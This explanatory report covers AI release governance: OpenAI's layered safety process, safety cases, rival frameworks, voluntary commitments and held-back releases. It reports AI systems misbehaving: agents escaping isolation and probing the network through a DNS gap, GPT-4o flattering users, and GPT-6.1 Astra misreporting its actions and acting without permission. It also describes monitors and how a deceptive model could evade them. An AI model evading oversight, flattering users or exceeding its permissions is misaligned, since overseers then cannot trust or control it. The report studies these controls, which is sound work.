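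The case for giving advisers no veto is that the chief executive is clearly responsible for the outcome, and the advisers can recommend caution without having to weigh the consequences of a delay. But the chief executive is also responsible for growth and revenue, and picks the people who advise on risk. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on directors who are willing to challenge management and who learn of a problem before the release.

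For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model. It also promises to describe the safeguards for any model beyond the High threshold, but it can summarise or redact all of this. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. OpenAI commits to outside testing only if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes OpenAI's practices for the purposes of Californian and EU law.

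OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would still have to be more protective than the other developer.

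### Three stages and four layers of protection

A check just before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The agents escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation, the kind of test that starts the release process, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. According to Constantin, Pachocki said OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

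In November 2026, OpenAI described a process that starts long before release. A model moves through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and must pass a safety review before each new stage. The fullest summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, lists four layers of protection: alignment, isolation and security, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring backed by people who can intervene.

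During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access. Each model runs with restricted permissions inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the model from the real one. A further barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of this isolation.

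Internal deployment greatly increases risk because employees begin to use the model for real work, which can give it access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and staff messages on Slack. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests its alignment and its monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. One test replays records of earlier coding work to see how the new model would have acted. Employees who use the model for coding must normally also use a tool that checks risky actions and sends them back to the employee for review.

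Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks on the model's safeguards, and rechecks any warnings from internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. After release, AI agents and human investigators look across many accounts for signs of hacking, weapons research and other misuse. OpenAI offers some of its models' most powerful abilities only to people it has screened, such as security specialists who defend computer systems.

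Several layers are safer than one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same trick defeats every layer, one in ten does. A model that can hide its intentions might pass an alignment test and evade a monitor in much the same way, so OpenAI can't estimate the overall risk just by multiplying the layers' failure rates.

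An incident on 20 September 2026 tested the layers. An agent in training got around its isolation by finding a gap in the system that translates website names into network addresses, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours.

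OpenAI now has a central switch that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but someone has to decide to give that instruction. The switch works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program, and if it breaks down, frontier models in research stop too.

These protections are expensive. Constantin reports that one new monitoring system, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's willingness to pay for the system is evidence that it takes the problem seriously, but a company under financial pressure could cut such monitoring to save money.

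### What a safety case adds

Under a capability threshold, a company has to act only when tests find a dangerous ability. A safety case requires the company to argue that the system is safe, even if tests have found no such ability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits this argument to deployment in a given context. An argument that a model is safe as a text-only chatbot would not cover the same model when it can control a computer.

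Suppose a company wants to show that a coding agent won't destroy a customer's database. It might argue that the agent can't reach the live database without permission, that a person must approve every deletion, and that the company can restore anything deleted by mistake. It would need evidence for each claim, such as attempts to break the access controls and a trial recovery from backups. A reviewer could ask whether tired employees approve deletions without reading them. If they do, the company has to fix that part of the argument or rely more on its backups.

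*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Explaining this is much harder if the model might interfere with the evidence. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety arguments for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and might also underperform on tests or undermine monitoring. One sketch relied on interpretability to look for signs of deception inside the model, which would require better tools than researchers have today.

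OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply the idea to reinforcement learning. They do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep records that a model cannot alter, and pause a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm. They should also hide the model's chain of thought from the automated graders that reward or penalise the model. Otherwise, a model that loses points for writing "I'll cheat" may learn to cheat without writing it.

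The guidelines also call for "blocking thresholds" for models that recognise when they are being tested. In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into formal rules. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought that fully carrying it out would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

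The value of a safety case depends on the people who challenge it, because the staff who write it usually want the project to go ahead, and a long document can make a weak argument look thorough. But unlike a list of test scores, a safety case gives a sceptical director or outside reviewer a specific argument to challenge.

### How Google and Anthropic decide

Google already uses safety cases as a condition of release. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it tests models for "critical capability levels" in areas that include weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation. The tests are meant to warn Google before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, Google reviews a safety case before releasing it and, for some advanced AI research abilities, also before using it internally on a large scale. Google added manipulation to its list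 in that version, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. The companies' lists therefore reflect choices about which harms matter as well as facts about the models.

The Google framework leaves approval to the company's own governance bodies, which can withhold it. An earlier version, from February 2025, named several internal councils that might be involved, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. The framework describes no separate procedure for the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to review a release, though the directors could still intervene using their ordinary powers. Google publishes model cards and, for some models, a separate report on the framework's tests.

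Anthropic reorganised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Version 3 dropped an earlier pledge to pause when safeguards fell short, and it relies on two kinds of publication. Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, how they might cause catastrophic harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk it thinks remains. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals for improving its safeguards and says it will report its progress towards them.

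A Risk Report can cover dangers that build up across several models, including models in internal use. A system card for a single release may miss these dangers. But a regular report is a weaker check on any particular release than a rule the company must satisfy beforehand. The roadmap's goals are also targets that the company doesn't have to meet before releasing a model.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying it out, decided together whether safeguards were sufficient. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust can choose a majority of the directors, who could overrule management, but it does not approve individual models.

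| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) |
| Who can overrule them | The board | Alphabet's board, through its ordinary powers | The board, most of whose members the trust can choose |
| What the company publishes | System cards, with test results and safeguards | Model cards and some framework reports | System cards, Risk Reports and safety roadmaps |

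In all three companies, the people who can stop a release work for the company or sit on its board. Anthropic's trust is the most independent of these arrangements on paper, but its main power is to replace directors over time, and a release decision may take only a few days.

### Is there a pass mark for hallucination or interpretability?

None of the three frameworks sets a maximum hallucination rate or a minimum level of interpretability for release. A false answer usually harms one person at a time, and someone can often correct it before it does damage. Hallucination therefore doesn't meet OpenAI's criterion for severity, and probably doesn't meet its criterion for irreversibility. As early as 2023, OpenAI treated hallucination as part of its wider safety work, outside the Preparedness Framework.

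In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released its o3 model the day after it updated the framework, even though o3 had a higher hallucination rate than the older o1. OpenAI reported in the system card that o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16% for o1. The newer model also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%, because it attempted more of them.

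A single limit on the rate of harm would be hard to set because the tolerable rate depends on how the model is used. But companies' frameworks focus on single disasters and can miss small harms that add up. If a chatbot gave slightly worse medical advice to each of its hundreds of millions of users, the total harm could be severe even if no single conversation caused severe harm.

Companies treat hallucination as a product quality problem. They measure error rates, train models to be more accurate, link answers to web pages and warn users to check important facts. In October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and asked the models to be open about what they do and don't know. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not fully meet the spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

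Links and warnings leave much of the checking to the user. A link helps only if the user opens it and the page supports the answer, and people tend to stop noticing a warning that appears under every conversation. Neither helps much when an agent carries out hundreds of steps that nobody reads.

Interpretability has a smaller role in the frameworks. OpenAI lists it among the techniques that could support a claim that a model is safe, for example by detecting or controlling deception, but a company can rely on other evidence instead. OpenAI's costly new monitoring system uses the model's activations to look for suspicious behaviour, though a classifier can raise an alarm without showing what triggered it.

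OpenAI's monitorability tests come closest to an interpretability requirement, because the company has to run them on a model before employees can use it for ordinary work. 日本時事新聞's summary of the tests gives no minimum score. A useful minimum for interpretability would also be hard to choose, because even if researchers could read half of a model's activations, far more than the J-lens reveals, that would not help much if the dangerous reasoning happened in the other half.

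### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The frameworks' thresholds also did not apply to one of OpenAI's best-known release mistakes. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people excessively, a fault called sycophancy. It praised poor ideas, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. In one widely shared exchange, it described a deliberately absurd business plan as genius.

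On 2 May, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had combined several training changes that had each looked helpful. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases.

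The update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to prefer it to the old version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already included guidance against flattery. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concern and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

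The user approval numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had also trained the model partly to win users' approval. A flattering model would do well in both training and evaluation. The testers' unease was harder to measure, but they were judging the answers for themselves.

OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used the new version. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. The next day it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. If OpenAI had let people download the model, it could not have recalled every copy.

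OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems would count as reasons to block a launch, even if the company could not measure them precisely and users seemed to like the model. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new versions early. It did not say how high a hallucination rate would have to be to block a launch.

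In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission (quoted by thezvi). Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, rather than with a fixed standard. If OpenAI judges each model mainly against the last one, its standard for release depends on how much misbehaviour it has already accepted.

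## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that were specific and required little effort, such as publishing a safety framework. They have done worse on promises that could delay a release or that outsiders cannot easily check. It is hard to be more exact because most of the promises came with no way to check whether companies were keeping them.

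A public promise made jointly with other companies ought to be harder to abandon than a company's own policy, because no single company can rewrite it the way OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework at any time. Large developers have signed or supported four such joint promises since 2023.

### Four sets of promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

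The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having their own staff and outsiders attack the models to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The other four commitments were to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on models' abilities and safety tests, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

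The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so read literally, a company could avoid them by releasing a model that only equalled its rivals' best. In September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect. But the White House set up no system for monitoring compliance, and only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything about what they had done.

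The next promises came in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. According to the British government's announcement, reproduced in FE News as *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, the frameworks were due by early 2025, and a company that could not keep risks below its thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

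That is the strongest promise in the four texts, because it describes a situation in which a company must stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted in full:

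- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

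Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company chooses its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

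On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and set dates. CNA (2026) reported that each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

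These dates make the accord much easier to check than the 2023 commitments. Their order is awkward, though, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has agreed on the minimum standards the auditor could apply. The auditor's reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. An auditor's findings would depend on the access it gets, which the accord does not specify.

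The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December. They grew out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks. The ten principles, summarised in Constantin's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026), include caution at the frontier, human accountability where the stakes are highest, a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design. Under one passage quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), developers and deployers would share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

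It isn't clear that any company has promised to do anything under the Dumfries House Principles on AI. Following the BBC, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists no signatories. It describes people from these companies as participants who contributed to the work, and says the aim was to frame values and limits, not "to prescribe a regulatory system".

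The four texts differ most in how easily an outsider could identify a broken promise.

| Text | Companies | A clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Releasing a major new model without a public report on it |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at the summit | Publishing no safety framework, or releasing a model that exceeds the company's own risk threshold |
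| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Having no external auditor after 31 December 2026 |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No published list of signatories | Hard to identify |

None of the four sets a penalty, although consumer law may sometimes apply to a company that misleads the public about what it does. Promises of this kind do have advantages. Wang and colleagues point out that companies can try different methods, concentrate on safety instead of minimising their legal risk, and use the same approach in countries with different laws. But a company can also sign, change nothing and look more responsible than it is.

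### What companies disclosed about their conduct

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the 2023 commitments. They turned 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for answers. A company earned a point for a phrase only if it had published enough evidence that it had done what the phrase required.

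Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They disagreed on 117, almost a quarter, before the whole team settled the final scores. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. The companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, for example, without saying how anyone would know whether they had.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 out of 30 points), then Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. These six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The other ten averaged 41%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

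Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got no points. (The paper also prints an average of 22.9%, but that is too high to be consistent with its company scores.) The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and half of the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

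All 16 companies had described what their models could do. This is weak evidence that the commitments worked, since a company has to describe a model anyway to sell it.

The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies received all four points automatically because they didn't make models that produce either. That added 13 percentage points to a company's total score, more than it could earn by answering every question about the security of its model weights.

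A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. The company may have protected its model weights well but kept the details secret, and there are good reasons to hide some of them from thieves. Still, on each of the three security questions, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping an attacker.

A high score can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

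The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed companies' behavior. A company that had been red-teaming its models for years got the same point as one that started because of its promise. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers already worked in ways that fit the commitments. If so, the White House commitments partly described good practice that would have existed without them.

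### What the written policies commit companies to

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was easy to check, and most of the companies that made it kept it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks from 12 companies and named six others that had promised one but had not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some of these 18 companies made the promise after the summit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

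A company can keep this promise by publishing a very weak framework, so Stelling and colleagues also examined what the frameworks commit companies to. They scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Their study first appeared in December 2025, and the scores here come from a revised version.

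They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave more weight to the ones they considered more important. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than loose wording such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible for this work.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Every company scored 10% or less for planning how to discover dangers nobody had yet thought of. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

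Even if comparing a young industry with aviation seems unfair, most companies could improve their policies a lot by adopting commitments that another AI company has already made. Stelling and colleagues, who accept that their criteria are an aspiration, calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks.

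These scores measure how complete and firm a policy is on paper. Stelling and colleagues did not test whether companies follow their policies or whether the procedures would work. A company could earn points for setting a capability threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model, while a company with careful staff but a short document would score badly.

The researchers also had to judge how fully a sentence met a criterion, and others might judge differently. They published their reasons for all 780 scores so readers could check them. They disclosed that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

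### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies' behaviour more broadly. For its Summer 2026 index, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence included company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and answers to a survey, which five of the companies returned. Seven experts in AI research and governance then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

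No company got an overall grade above C+. Anthropic did best, with 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest area was existential safety, meaning a company's plans for controlling AI that equals or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in this area, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

The table shows the companies that appear in at least two of the three assessments. The columns use different scales, so readers can compare companies within a column but not across columns.

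| Company | Disclosed conduct on the 2023 commitments | Written safety framework | Expert grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
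| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

Expert graders can consider things that a checklist misses. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's framework slightly higher than Google's, partly because Google's wording left more to the company's discretion. The institute's reviewers placed Google well ahead of Meta after considering Google's wider record, including its tests and published research.

This breadth makes it harder to see where a grade came from. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own aims. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that disagrees with this policy can lose marks even if it handles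 its own models carefully.

All three assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or near the top, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, so those two partly overlap. All three also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish a lot. None can verify what happens inside a company.

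### Promises that companies rewrote

The Seoul promise to stop if a model is too dangerous should matter most when a company is close to its risk limits. Yet the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

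A company that changes its pledge before the pledge applies hasn't, strictly speaking, broken it. The Seoul text still forbids releasing a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds, but the company sets those thresholds in its own framework and can comply by raising them.

Companies have good reasons to revise these documents, since a fixed pledge would soon be out of date. They wrote the early versions before they had much experience testing for dangerous abilities, and some later changes made the policies stricter, as when Google added manipulation to the risks its policy covers.

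Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a list of changes with a reason for each. Without such a list, outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has learned something or is lowering its standards because they have become inconvenient.

xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results.

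### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was late in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. It released the model to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 and to users of the free Gemini app a few days later, without a model card. Google had promised the White House to publish reports on major new models, including the results of safety tests. In Seoul, it had promised to be open about how it was carrying out its commitments.

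Google replied that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the company had already tested the model's safety and red-teamed it. She said Google wanted feedback from a limited release and would publish the model card when the model became generally available.

Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model and two months before declaring it generally available. Outside experts complained that the card was thin and didn't mention the tests required by Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google published a fuller version at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's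 AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Google's reply has some merit. Nothing suggests that Google skipped its safety tests, and a three-week delay is much less serious than never publishing. The commitments also didn't set a deadline or specify whether an experimental release counted.

But the distinction between an experimental and a general release made little difference to users. In March they could already ask the model for medical advice or give it their code, and it could make the same mistakes as in June. If a company can postpone its report by calling a release experimental, it decides when its own promise begins to apply. A better commitment would require the company to publish the report on the day the public first gets access, as other developers often do already.

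### Lessons from chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries tried self-regulation long before AI companies did. Two American programmes had similar origins but produced very different evidence.

In 1988, the US chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people four years earlier, and the industry feared strict new laws. Members had to accept the programme's principles and follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. But in the early years, members reported on their own progress without independent inspections, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

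In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether companies in Responsible Care improved faster than companies outside it. US law already required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. King and Lenox adjusted these figures for how harmful each chemical was, then compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry.

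Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they were slower. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without penalties can attract companies that want the good name without making the effort.

Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it reduced accidents at its members' plants by about two-thirds. This is plausibly because an explosion is expensive for the company and attracts public attention, while routine pollution mainly harms the neighbours. If so, the programme worked best where companies already had strong reasons to improve. AI companies' record on the 2023 commitments looks similar, since all of them described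 their models' abilities but few disclosed much about security.

America's nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it worked. INPO sent each plant a team of experts that included experienced staff from other operators. The team watched people work, graded the plant and told its managers what to fix. The grades were confidential, but INPO shared them with the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the others.

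This pressure sometimes failed. INPO complained for years about poor management at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, but the company did too little about it. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a severe criticism of its management, and the top executives soon left. Rees argued that INPO's influence depended on the regulator, because executives knew that if they ignored their peers, an agency with the power to close the plant might step in.

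The evidence for INPO is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. American reactors became more reliable during the 1980s, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so Rees had no non-members to compare them with. He shows in detail how peer pressure could work, but not how much of the improvement came from it.

The nuclear and chemical industries both acted after a disaster and knew that another could hurt every company, so a shared reputation can't explain why INPO seems to have worked better. Unlike the chemical industry, INPO sent inspectors to see how plants operated, and managers who ignored them faced serious consequences. Nuclear operators also had less reason to resist, since most were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers and could share their mistakes without helping a rival.

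AI companies could copy INPO's inspections more easily than they could reproduce the lack of competition among its members. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers, so a company that delays a model may lose business to the others. They would also need to agree on what a well-run company looks like, which is harder for a technology that changes every few months than it was for reactors that ran for decades.

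The 2026 accord has some of what made INPO effective. An outside auditor is to check whether each company's controls work, and a board committee is to make sure the company fixes any problems. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord doesn't require auditors to use the same grades or share their results with the other companies. Chief executives therefore wouldn't face the comparison that INPO forced on plant managers.

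The accord also lacks a regulator with a clear duty to intervene. LaCasse reported that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses the December and January deadlines. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to have Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, but the government has not said it would use such powers against a company that ignores its auditor.

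## What happened when companies held models back?

Since 2019, AI companies have held back several releases before the models did any known harm. They have also paused training, but in the known cases only after their models had misbehaved. Competition clearly ended one of these episodes, at Google in 2023. Most of the others that have ended did so when the company decided its safeguards were good enough. In 2026, the US government penalised Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on how the military could use its models.

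The known cases are not a fair sample. A company can delay a model, or overrule staff who wanted to delay it, and outsiders may never hear about it. Most of the known cases are public because a company chose to announce them. The rest came out through journalists, a victim or a lawsuit.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage a user typed. Nobody was known to have done harm with it, but OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and online impersonations in bulk. It therefore published a small version with 124 million weights and withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

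The delay gave OpenAI time to study the risk with four outside institutions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text the models had written. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 of the version OpenAI had released in August, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

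By then, withholding the model had become less useful because two computer science graduates of Brown University had published their own version of the full model in August. They estimated that the computing needed to train it had cost about $50,000.

The GPT-2 episode doesn't show whether OpenAI prevented any harm by delaying the model's release. Propagandists may have made little use of GPT-2 because the delay gave others time to prepare, or because the model wasn't good enough to be worth the trouble. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The delay cost OpenAI little, since it wasn't yet selling its models.

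### Google's LaMDA and the arrival of ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021 and kept it from the public. Two of its developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted Google to release it. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, executives turned them down repeatedly, at least once because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

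In August 2022, Google let some users try narrow demonstrations of LaMDA, but outsiders could not test the full chatbot, so they could not judge Google's reasons for withholding it. One reason was Google's reputation. CNBC reported that after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's leaders told staff that the company had more to lose from false answers than a small start-up did.

Less than four months later, Google opened Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list. Prakash (2023) wrote in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* that ChatGPT had forced Google to bring a product to market quickly. About 80,000 employees had already tried Bard, and Google had invited 10,000 trusted testers from varied backgrounds, but Pichai still warned staff that "things will go wrong".

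Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that members of Google's responsible-AI team had judged Bard unready because it could cause harm, and that their manager, Jen Gennai, had overruled them. Gennai replied that she had raised the risks with senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

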